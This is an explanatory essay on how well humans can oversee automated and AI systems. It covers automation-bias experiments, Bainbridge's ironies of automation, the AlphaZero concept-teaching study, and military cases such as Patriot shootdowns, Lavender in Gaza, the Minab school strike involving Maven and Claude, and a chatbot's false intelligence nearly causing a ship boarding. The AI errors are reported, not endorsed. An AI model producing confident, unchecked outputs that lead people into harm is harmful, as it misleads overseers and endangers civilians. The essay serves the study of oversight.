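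A patient's trust in a surgeon is reasonable because other people can follow what the surgeon does. Colleagues can review the operation, an examining board has tested the surgeon, and there are records of how earlier patients fared. Similarly, a reader who cannot follow a proof ordinarily relies on mathematicians who can. This is harder when the experts also struggle to follow the work. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about an earlier set of research problems, said that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI's staff took responsibility for the correctness of proofs whose arguments the model had generated. That makes clear who is accountable for any mistakes, but it isn't evidence that the proofs are correct.

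In late October 2026 OpenAI also claimed that its model had proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematical foundations of particle physics. According to Hindustan Times, the company is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, and the committee wants to be convinced the proof is correct before releasing it. Everyone else is relying on the committee, which has to judge the proof for itself.

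A good track record can take the place of an expert who follows each step. Chess players trust programs they don't understand because the programs have beaten people for decades. But a track record is evidence only about cases like those in the record, and it must be very long to reveal a rare disaster, as in the earlier example of one faulty action in 10,000.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

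Experts who cannot follow a system might be able to learn how. Google DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero became stronger than any human player by playing against itself, without studying human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that many human chess concepts can nevertheless be recovered from its network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that human players do not have and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

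They represented each concept as a direction in the network's internal activity that separated AlphaZero's preferred line of play from inferior lines in its search. They kept a concept only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples and AlphaZero's games captured it better than grandmasters' games did. They turned the remaining concepts into chess puzzles, with AlphaZero's move as the solution.

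Four grandmasters took part, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each first tried puzzles on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred moves and continuations for the same positions, with no explanation in words, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Out of 12 puzzles, one grandmaster went from 0 to 5 correct, another from 4 to 7 and a third from 3 to 5. The fourth went from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two.

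This is good evidence that the best human players can learn some of what AlphaZero has learned, but weaker evidence that these players learned the particular concepts. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and accept that the lesson may partly have encouraged the players to look for stranger moves in general. The study had no comparison group of grandmasters who took both tests without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, which would have helped to distinguish this effect from learning the concepts.

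The scores are a little discouraging for anyone who hopes that overseers can catch up with their machines. After the lesson, the grandmasters still chose a different move from AlphaZero's in 27 of the 51 puzzles. These positions were unusually difficult, so the figure does not carry over to ordinary play. But a grandmaster with the power to overrule AlphaZero in them would have done so more often than not, and would have made the position worse by AlphaZero's evaluation.

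An overseer can also agree with a machine without fully understanding it. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), a preprint of the study, describes a grandmaster who found AlphaZero's pawn move before any teaching and grasped the general plan behind it, but missed a queen move that belonged to the plan. In a later puzzle on the same concept, the grandmaster considered AlphaZero's move and rejected it. An overseer who approved the pawn move with the same understanding would have approved the right action for only some of the right reasons, and no one could have told that from the approval.

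### Is advanced AI incomprehensible in principle?

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks overseers will never be able to fully understand advanced systems. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he argues that for some decisions, no human can completely understand a completely accurate explanation. His reasoning is roughly that a large network's decision depends on an enormous number of factors, so an explanation that includes them all is too long for anyone to take in, while a shorter one leaves something out.

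Put like this, the claim is probably true, but it is about complete explanations. Nobody could take in a complete explanation of why a car skidded, down to the last irregularity in the tyre, but "there was ice on the road" is usually enough for the driver. To show that people cannot control advanced systems, Yampolskiy would also need to show that short explanations leave out something the overseer needs. He could fairly reply that people know from long experience which details of a skid they can ignore, while with a neural network they may not know whether the omitted factor was the one that mattered.

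The AlphaZero study is evidence against any strong version of his thesis, which holds that people cannot understand a system that outperforms them. It is only weak evidence against the weaker version, that some decisions will always remain beyond human understanding, because Schut and colleagues deliberately selected concepts that looked teachable.

Bastounis and colleagues argue that faithfully translating ordinary mathematical writing into Lean is, in general, harder than the halting problem, so no method can work for every text. They were still able to compare particular passages of the Navier–Stokes proof with the Lean code and find where the two differed, although they describe the manual checking as delicate and very time-consuming. For an overseer with a deadline, the difficulty of manual checking may matter more than the lack of a universal method.

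### Explanations when time is short

An explanation can help an overseer in a hurry by pointing to something they can check. If an early-warning system reports that a bright flash over a particular missile field triggered the alarm, an officer can ask whether ground radars detect anything coming from there. The officer can do this without understanding the software or believing the explanation. If the system reports only a 97% probability of attack, the officer has nothing to check except the system itself.

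An overseer cannot be sure that a short explanation describes how the system reached its conclusion. The chatbot's Lean proof had different steps from the argument it was supposed to translate, and a system's stated reasons may also differ from what produced its decision. A fluent explanation may make a mistaken recommendation more persuasive, which adds to the risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it.

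Reading time also limits what an overseer can understand. At 240 words a minute, a reviewer with 7.2 seconds per action can read about 29 words, with no time left to check whether they are true. A longer explanation would be more informative but would delay her further. Overseers therefore need much of their understanding before an alarm sounds. The grandmasters studied AlphaZero's solutions at length before they saw the new puzzles, and Petrov already knew that his satellites were unreliable when the siren went off.

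## How people perform when they supervise automation

People usually learn to understand a system by operating it, and automation takes most of that work away from them. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described the consequences for industrial plants and aircraft. She observed that designers often automate because they think operators are unreliable, but then leave the operators every task that nobody knows how to automate. The operators must notice when the automatic controls have gone wrong and take over.

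Operators rarely have to take over from an automated system, and doing so is very hard. Something is probably wrong with the plant by then, so they need to take unusual actions, with more skill than normal running requires. But they have spent months watching the controls, which is poor practice for using them. A bottle factory manager stays in practice if the line jams every day, but if it jams once in five years, she may have to work from the manual. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

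The owner installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to monitor it. The computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, so the operator cannot verify each decision as it happens. He can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the owner automated because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear why anyone should prefer the operator's judgement to the computer's.

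In her paper, Bainbridge argues from other people's studies and does not measure how large these effects are. Her argument matters less for plants that can shut down simply and safely, and she recommends that those plants do so automatically. The problems she describes are most serious for systems that cannot just stop, such as an aircraft in flight.

### Attention, skill and the state of the plant

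Supervision can fail because people stop paying attention. Bainbridge concludes from Mackworth's vigilance experiments that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. She therefore wanted alarms to detect problems, although somebody still has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

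Even an alert operator can fail after losing skill. Experienced operators bring a plant to a new level of output smoothly and with few actions, while inexperienced ones make it swing above and below the target. Bainbridge expected experienced operators to lose this skill if they only monitored the plant. They might then make the plant swing while responding to a fault, and be unable to tell whether the fault or their own corrections caused the swings. She also worried that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had once run them by hand, since their successors would not have that experience.

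Even an alert and skilled operator can be unaware of what the plant is doing. People who controlled plants by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who takes over from a machine in an emergency doesn't have that time. Researchers call the resulting slow or poor performance the out-of-the-loop problem. In a presentation on automation in aviation, SA Technologies divides the problem into trouble detecting that the system has failed and trouble working out what state it is in.

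In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people an expert system, a program that applies experts' rules, to help with a navigation task. When the system failed, people with low situation awareness took longer to decide what to do. People's awareness depended heavily on how much control they had kept while the system was working. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of low awareness was the change from actively working on the problem to passively receiving answers.

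Operators who supervise automation can stop paying attention, lose their skills, or lose track of what the plant is doing, and these failures need different remedies. An alarm gets the attention of an inattentive operator but does not restore lost skill. An hour in a simulator restores some skill, but the operator still needs information about the current state of the plant.

Automation bias can affect people who are alert and skilled. It produces errors of omission, when people miss a problem because the machine did not alert them to it, and errors of commission, when they follow a machine's instruction although other evidence contradicts it. In an error of commission, the overseer may not have checked the other evidence, may have checked it and discounted it, or may have looked at it without taking it in.

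### Students with an unreliable assistant

Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, ran several experiments on automation bias with Kathleen Mosier and others. *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes one in which 80 students used a simple flight simulator. They kept a marker on a moving target, watched four gauges, and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed certain points on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do.

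The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave wrong instructions for another six. Skitka told the students who had the aid that it was imperfect but that their gauges and other instruments were always right, so they could have caught every mistake by checking the instruments.

The students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce. Those without it missed an average of 0.18 of the same six, so the events were easy to notice for people who knew they had to look. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. All but one followed at least one, and almost a quarter followed all six. They underestimated how often the aid announced events, guessing about 81% on average when the actual figure was 94%.

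Skitka, Mosier and Burdick appear to have published this experiment in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). They state in the abstract that students without the aid outperformed those with it. This is true of the events the aid got wrong, but over all 100 events the aided students averaged 88.7 correct responses and the others 83.7, according to the NASA report. Aided students gave about six fewer correct responses than the others when the aid failed and about eleven more when it worked.

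Anyone who always obeyed the aid would have scored 88, so the students' own judgment added less than one correct response in a hundred. That is a poor result, given that their instruments were perfectly accurate. The experiment gives an employer reason to buy the aid, but not to count on the students to catch its mistakes.

The evidence is mixed on whether professionals, who have more to lose than students in a laboratory, are more careful. Mosier, Skitka and Heers ran simulated flights in which pilots who fly with electronic cockpit displays could make either kind of error. The pilots who felt personally accountable for their performance double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors than the others. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found that wrong suggestions from a computer made radiologists less accurate at reading mammograms, whatever their level of experience.

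Machines in laboratory experiments also fail far more often than most employers would tolerate. Skitka's students encountered a mistake about every five and a half minutes, while a real operator may go years without one. Lyell and Coiera (2016) reviewed earlier research and found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently highly accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varies. Professional training may help real operators, but the long wait between failures probably makes their job harder than the students'.

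### Identifying aircraft with advice

In a much larger experiment, described in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, each person identified ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice, which they were told came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and chose at random whether its advice was right.

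The researchers expected people who knew a little about AI to rely on it most. They combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into an index of AI background, and estimated that someone at the bottom had a 20% chance of changing an answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25% in the middle of the index and fell to 16% at the top. This pattern fits their theory, but few people scored near the top, and only 25 of about 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

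Changing an answer after AI advice is also not necessarily automation bias. In the practice rounds, people correctly identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five, when guessing would have got them 2.5. People this close to guessing have good reason to accept advice from a system that has supposedly passed extensive tests. Those who got every practice aircraft right changed their answers after AI advice less often (18% of the time) than those who got none right (over 25%), which is sensible.

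Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure automation bias directly, they counted how often people switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in the easier rounds, where a careful person could see the right answer. The cadets did this in 3.9% of the rounds with AI advice, and the comparison group in 9.0%. For only the rounds in which the advice was wrong, and after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores, the estimates are 8.3% and 18.2%.

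People preparing for a military career made less than half as many of these errors, which qualifies the pessimistic reading of the earlier experiments. Their training may not be the reason, however. West Point selects its students, the cadets took the survey in 2025 and the public in 2022, and the cadets were already much better at the task (77% correct in practice, against 52%). They were also students on an international relations course, and no lives depended on their answers. The design could not measure errors of omission, because participants could correct an answer only after receiving advice.

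Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. They call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use good advice because it comes from a machine. The figure is doubtful because they say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer, yet they counted 516 rounds for the cadets. That is nearly all of the cadets' easier rounds with AI advice, of which there should have been about 520. The 45% therefore probably includes many rounds in which a cadet answered correctly, the AI gave the same answer, and the cadet kept it.

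Algorithm aversion can do serious harm. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

### When an overseer creates more errors than she corrects

An overseer who distrusts her machine can make its results worse, even if she is fairly good at catching its mistakes. In an invented example, a machine makes 10,000 decisions and gets 100 of them wrong. The overseer catches 60 of the errors but also wrongly overrides 5% of the correct decisions, which is 495.

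The machine makes 100 errors, and the supervisor corrects 60 of them. She also overrides 495 of the 9,900 correct decisions, so her interventions increase the number of wrong decisions from 100 to 535.

Her work may still be worthwhile, because the two kinds of mistake need not cost the same. If the machine approves medicines, missing a poisonous one is far worse than holding back a safe one for another test. She does more good than harm if the 60 errors she corrects would have cost more than the 495 she creates, which means that a missed error must cost more than 495 ÷ 60 = 8.25 times as much as a wrong override. In general, for a machine with error rate *p*, an overseer who catches a share *c* of its errors and wrongly overrides a share *f* of its correct decisions is worth having only if

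*cost of a missed error ÷ cost of a wrong override > f(1 − p) ÷ cp*

The threshold depends heavily on how good the machine is. The table compares different machines with the same overseer and the same 10,000 decisions.

| Machine's error rate | Errors she corrects | Errors she creates | How many times more a missed error must cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 | 450 | 0.75 |
| 1% | 60 | 495 | 8.25 |
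| 0.1% | 6 | about 500 | about 83 |

The overseer of the worst machine is useful even if a missed error and a wrong override are equally harmful, but with the best machine she is useful only if a missed error would be close to a disaster. The table probably overstates her usefulness with the best machine, because it assumes she still catches 60% of errors when they occur once in a thousand decisions, and research on vigilance suggests she would catch fewer. Reducing her wrong overrides from 5% to 0.5% would lower the threshold for the 1% machine from 8.25 to 0.825. An employer who wants to improve her work should therefore measure how often she wrongly overrules the machine as well as how many errors she catches. The calculation leaves out her salary and any delay she causes.

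Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled the results of more than a hundred studies and found, according to *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), that people working with AI did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combinations lost performance in decision-making tasks and gained in tasks that involved creating something. They also tended to lose performance where the AI alone was better than the people, and to gain where it was not.

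A person and an AI together can do worse than the AI alone and still do better than the person alone. A hospital that wants to help its doctors should therefore compare the combination with the doctors alone, while one that plans to add a doctor as a check on a machine should compare it with the machine alone. In the second case, the pooled evidence gives the hospital little reason to assume that the check will reduce errors. It might still want the doctor there to prevent the few errors that kill people, because an average accuracy score counts those the same as minor ones.

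### Training, warnings and a second pair of eyes

Skitka's report also describes a test of several remedies on 144 students who used the same simulator. Some worked alone and others in pairs, in which a co-pilot helped watch the instruments. One group heard that they could check the aid's instructions against the instruments, another heard that they must, and a third also learned about automation bias and the two kinds of error it causes. For half the students, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction from the aid.

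Only the lesson about automation bias clearly worked. Students who received it followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those told they could check and 3.31 for those told they must. The co-pilot and the on-screen reminder made no detectable difference. Nothing reduced errors of omission, a result that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick repeat in their published account. This may be because a missing instruction, unlike a wrong one, gives a trained person nothing to be suspicious of.

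Skitka's co-pilot result casts doubt on organisations' use of a second signature as a safeguard. Her co-pilots were students who also had multiplication problems to do, so a professional crew might do better, but she reports that automation bias persisted in a related study of two-pilot crews.

In an experiment by Mosier and colleagues, telling pilots that they would have to answer for their decisions had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable made fewer errors, but they may simply have been more careful people.

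Another proposal is to tell overseers how uncertain the machine is. Kahn and colleagues found that cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as having passed extensive tests as when it was described as still in testing. The young members of the public responded about equally to both descriptions. So information about reliability can influence people who are prepared to use it. However, the descriptions applied to the adviser as a whole and did not indicate which answers were wrong, which is what an overseer most needs to know.

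Some designers want to make people commit to their own judgement before they see the machine's. Both aircraft experiments had every participant do this, so they cannot show whether it helps. Bainbridge describes a study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made performance worse, because the operators made the decisions anyway and then had the extra work of checking the computer. Deciding first also takes time, and an overseer with 7.2 seconds per action may be unable to do it.

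Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs get people to engage critically with a machine's output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. Skitka's results suggest that telling people to verify is not enough, since her instruction and her reminder both failed. The two sets of findings fit together better if the design itself makes people check, for example by requiring the manager to enter the stock figure from the warehouse before she can approve a batch. Even this may fail if the manager learns to type the number without thinking, as Bainbridge's operators did with their logs.

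Adaptive automation changes the division of work as conditions change, usually by giving the computer more to do when the person is busy. The studies that Bainbridge reviews suggest that this can work but is hard to get right. In one, people did better without an autopilot when they had a single thing to control, but better with one in a complex cockpit simulator. In another, people willingly left decisions to the computer when they had little to do and overrode it much more often when they were busy, which is the reverse of what adaptive automation needs. People must also know which tasks the computer has taken over, or each may leave a problem to the other. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) warns that automation can harm performance if it merely makes the operator's workload more diffuse.

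To keep operators skilled, Bainbridge suggested letting them control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or giving them time on a simulator. Because a simulator cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, she wanted training to teach general strategies as well as responses to known failures. These suggestions are sensible given her argument, but she did not test them. She thought human skill was useless for failures that develop within a few seconds, and that only a reliable automatic response would work. If nobody could provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she advised against building the plant.

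### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that when an automated system fails, blame can fall on the human operator nearest to it, even if that person had little control over it. The operator then protects the system and the organisations behind it, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

The factory manager who receives a thousand proposed batches a day could end up in this position. If one of them ruins a customer, the records will show that she approved it. They are less likely to show that she had time to read fewer than a quarter of them, or that the owner decided how many she would receive. Operators may also accidentally make themselves look worse. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots were prone to "remember" seeing expected cues that had not been there, and an investigator could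 easily mistake such a memory for a lie.

An organisation may have reasons to want a human overseer. Ben Green, whom Wilson and colleagues quote, argues that policies requiring human oversight let government agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid accountability for the resulting harm. Wilson and colleagues add that European data protection law gives people certain rights only when a machine alone made the decision about them. A reviewer who approves everything may therefore remove those rights without helping the person affected.

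Some operators who get the blame had enough control to prevent the error, so they are not crumple zones. Skitka's students had accurate gauges, enough time to read them and a warning that the aid made mistakes, so one could fairly say that each of them should have looked. Yet all except one followed at least one wrong instruction. When nearly everybody makes the same mistake, replacing the last person who made it will do little to prevent the next one. If an organisation instructs staff through its procedures to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, as Kahn and colleagues put it, the blame belongs with the operator's superiors, because she is doing what they told her to do.

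## Human approval in war: Patriot, Gaza and Iran

Military procedures usually leave the decision to use force with a person, even when a machine finds the target. How much that person can do depends on what she can see, how much time she has and what her superiors expect. Investigators and journalists have reported that people approved or failed to stop attacks on the wrong targets in Iraq, Gaza and Iran, and that machines played a large part in choosing those targets.

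### Patriot, 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks objects by radar and fires interceptor missiles at them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units were assigned to stop ballistic missiles but not aircraft. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. In March and April they shot down a British fighter and an American fighter, killing three crew members, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*.

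The Defense Science Board (2005) reviewed the shootdowns for the Pentagon. Patriot had classified one aircraft as an attacking anti-radiation missile and the other as an attacking ballistic missile. The board often lacked the data to establish exactly why such incidents had happened. Postol, a missile specialist at MIT, suggested in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft* that two similar radars tracking a single object could have produced false missile tracks.

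The crews saw the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. A friendly aircraft should also have answered Patriot's coded request to identify itself, but the board found that this system performed very poorly. The same weakness had appeared in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

The crews also could not easily check an icon against another source. The board found that Patriot units, radar aircraft and warships were a long way from routinely sharing and matching their data, though people tended to assume they did. A battery's closest link was to its battalion headquarters, and even that was sometimes weak. A Patriot crew might have had only the icon to go on, whereas Petrov had other evidence to weigh against his computer's alarm.

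A crew that sees a missile icon has very little time to decide. Neither aircraft was attacking anyone, so the crews could safely have waited. But anyone who believed the icon also had to believe that there was no time to doubt it. The misclassification, rather than the actual situation or the crews' superiors, created the time pressure, and a reliable second source could have removed that pressure.

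The board also criticised Patriot's largely automatic protocol and the training that had taught crews to trust the software. The protocol left crews closer to supervising the system than to approving each engagement. Such automation and trust would be necessary in a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights.

Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, only about one for every 20,500 of those flights, but these made up 18% of its eleven engagements. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory gives the same percentage and calls it unacceptable. The 18% is the figure that matters to an operator, because she has to decide only when a missile icon appears, and by then the thousands of aircraft that Patriot classified correctly are irrelevant. Nobody could have known the figure before the war, but planners presumably knew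 that friendly aircraft would vastly outnumber enemy missiles, which was a good reason to teach operators some suspicion.

The board wanted operators to have more oversight and control, with new software, displays and training to support them. The displays matter as much as the authority to refuse, because an operator who still sees only a missile icon has no better reason to refuse than before. The board also recommended safe corridors for aircraft returning to base, which would protect them without requiring a crew to judge each one correctly.

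### Gaza

The evidence on Gaza is weaker because it is largely anonymous testimony that the Israeli military disputes. In 2023 and 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call described two systems that proposed bombing targets. Gospel marked buildings, and Lavender marked people as suspected militants. Keating (2026) writes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that +972 reported that Israeli personnel often served as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender early in the war, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10% of the time.

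By this account, an intelligence officer had to approve each person Lavender marked and could refuse. One source told +972 that he usually spent about twenty seconds on each target, making sure it was a man. That check would show if Lavender had marked a woman by mistake, but it could not distinguish a militant from a male civilian who had a similar name or a militant's old phone.

If Lavender marked 1,000 people and was wrong about 10% of them, it would have marked about 100 people wrongly. An officer who knew the error rate still would not know which 100. At twenty seconds each, he could approve the whole list in less than six hours. If he needed ten minutes to examine the evidence on each person, the list would take 167 hours, or about four working weeks. The reported pressure to produce more targets would make the shorter check hard to resist, even for an officer who thought it inadequate.

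The 10% figure concerns the people Lavender marked. It does not measure what share of those killed were civilians, since a bomb aimed at a militant may also kill his family and neighbours. The figure also depends on whom the army counts as a militant.

The Israeli military has denied using an AI system to identify terrorists. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. The directives and the testimony could both be accurate, because an army can require an independent examination and still give its officers only twenty seconds to do it. Records of how long officers spent on each approval and how often they refused would be much better evidence than either.

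### Iran, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One was an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Reports of the death toll differ. In March, Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reported at least 168 dead, more than 100 of them under twelve, citing UN and Iranian officials. In June, the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reported nearly 200 dead, including an estimated 120 children. In September, the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reported more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children.

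The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike. The two Los Angeles Times articles rely largely on anonymous people familiar with an internal Pentagon investigation. The Pentagon has not released the findings, and in October advisers to the defence secretary intended to withhold them until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. UN investigators said in September that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime.

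The building's history is the best-established part of the story because outsiders could check it. The school stood on land that had belonged to a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 the school was walled off from the base and had separate entrances, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and painted walls. Reuters found that the school had its own website.

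The American targeting database still listed the site as a military facility. According to people familiar with the investigation, an analyst noticed changes there in 2019 and recorded them in a tool not connected to the database. Others reviewed the building several times in later years, but nobody corrected the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and often relies on people entering information by hand. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, said it could not meet current needs.

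Planners loaded the site into the Maven Smart System along with other possible targets. Maven, made by Palantir, combines more than 150 kinds of data and helps officers choose targets and coordinate attacks. In past conflicts, staff took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets. For Iran, Maven cut much of that work to several minutes, people involved in the investigation told Bloomberg in a report carried by the Los Angeles Times.

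Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that humans still had final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. Military doctrine also makes commanders responsible for deciding what to strike, and a target traditionally passes through intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. More people therefore probably reviewed the school as a target than reviewed anything a Patriot crew fired at.

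The administration wanted an overwhelming attack on the first day, which left less time to finalise the targets. Planners prepared targets before the attack began, so dividing 24 hours by 1,000 targets, which gives 86 seconds each, does not show how long reviewers had. Officials have not said how long anyone spent on the school.

More than six years passed between the analyst's note and the missile strike, which left far more time to catch the mistake than there was in the Patriot or Knight Capital cases. The people who reviewed the building in those years were not rushed by an imminent attack, but they still left the entry unchanged. One more day before the strike might have made no difference if reviewers had spent it reading the same record.

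Other checks might have helped. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90%, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. None of these teams reviewed the site. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and it is unclear whether one would have raised doubts about Minab. Doctrine also offers commanders an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target, including any new imagery. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it for the opening day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". Central Command vetted targets before the war, but The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that it remains unclear whether the command used this procedure.

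### AI's part in the Minab strike

Former military officials told Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame for the strike, because people had supplied Maven with stale data. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

They have a good case about the origin of the error. The false entry was years old, and none of these accounts describes an AI system mistaking a picture of a school for a naval base. But a machine can contribute to a disaster by making people less likely to notice someone else's error. The officials who described the investigation said that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why. If the officials are right, some staff left the checking to Maven, while Palantir considered it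 the government's job.

Maven may also have contributed by letting planners list more targets. Suppose that one database entry in 1,000 is dangerously out of date, and that planners choose entries at random. A list of 100 targets then has about a 10% chance of including at least one bad entry, and a list of 1,000 has about a 63% chance. Software that makes the longer list possible raises the risk of a disaster without making any single choice worse. It is unclear whether this mattered in Minab, since the Revolutionary Guard's navy was a high priority and planners might have included the site even on a much shorter list.

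Checking the records did not speed up with the rest of the process. Starting in 2017, American intelligence staff took more than a year to update several thousand outdated targets in North Korea, using new satellite images and other sources. No staff could have updated 1,000 entries this way in the minutes Maven needed to help prepare a list.

Accounts of what the AI did also differ. Military Times reports that Maven used Claude, a model made by Anthropic, to rank targets by importance and draft legal justifications. It also reports that the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Neither figure shows whether Claude suggested the school.

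The drafting of legal justifications deserves more attention. A lawyer can learn from a well-written justification why the strike would be lawful if the entry were correct, but not whether the entry is correct. A fluent draft could easily make her think someone has checked.

After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inaccuracies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work said these functions had already caught some anomalies. Central Command also tightened its targeting procedures, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Some targeting experts want targets automatically compared with public sources such as Google Maps. Such a comparison could plausibly have identified a school that had its own website.

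This is a sensible use of software, because the staff cannot compare every entry on a list of 1,000 with outside sources and software can. But people who wrongly expected Maven to flag stale intelligence now have some reason to expect it, so they may check even less carefully when it flags nothing, as Skitka's students apparently did when their aid gave no alert. Central Command could test for this by planting false entries in exercises and counting how many its staff find when Maven misses them.

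### The Chinese ship

CNN reported on 18 September 2026 that a false intelligence report had almost led the American military to board a Chinese vessel in the Middle East. CNN cited four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment.

The fullest retelling is Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*. During the war with Iran, an analyst at Special Operations Command gave intelligence about a Chinese ship's cargo manifest to a chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft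 were in the air when officials looked at the report more closely and found the mistake. CNN could not establish what the cargo was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

One source said the episode "almost started a war", but that is one person's untestable judgement of what China would have done. As far as the officers preparing the boarding knew, they had no machine to oversee. They had a document in a format they trusted, and in the past such a document would normally have meant that a trained person had weighed the evidence. The second use of AI removed a clue that might have made them suspicious.

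Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to feel confident in an assessment while seeing much less of what it is based on. The officers could have checked the chatbot's claims before the aircraft took off if those claims had been labelled and their source documents listed.

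Human review worked here, though late. An official decided to look again when the military had not yet boarded the ship. But Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that officials familiar with the various AI systems in use said there was no single standard for checking their output. The second look may therefore have depended on somebody's initiative, which nobody can count on for every report.

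### People with and without machines

The people in these cases could have refused, but they could not tell from the information in front of them that they should. A Patriot crew had an icon, an Israeli officer reportedly had a name and twenty seconds, and Central Command's reviewers had a record years out of date. The officers who prepared to board the Chinese ship had a report that looked like any other, and they avoided a mistake because someone checked the evidence behind it.

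People would not necessarily have done better alone. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians after a misidentification. The Biden administration responded by building up the civilian-harm teams that Hegseth later cut. During the invasion of Iraq, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery because he believed it was an enemy missile system.

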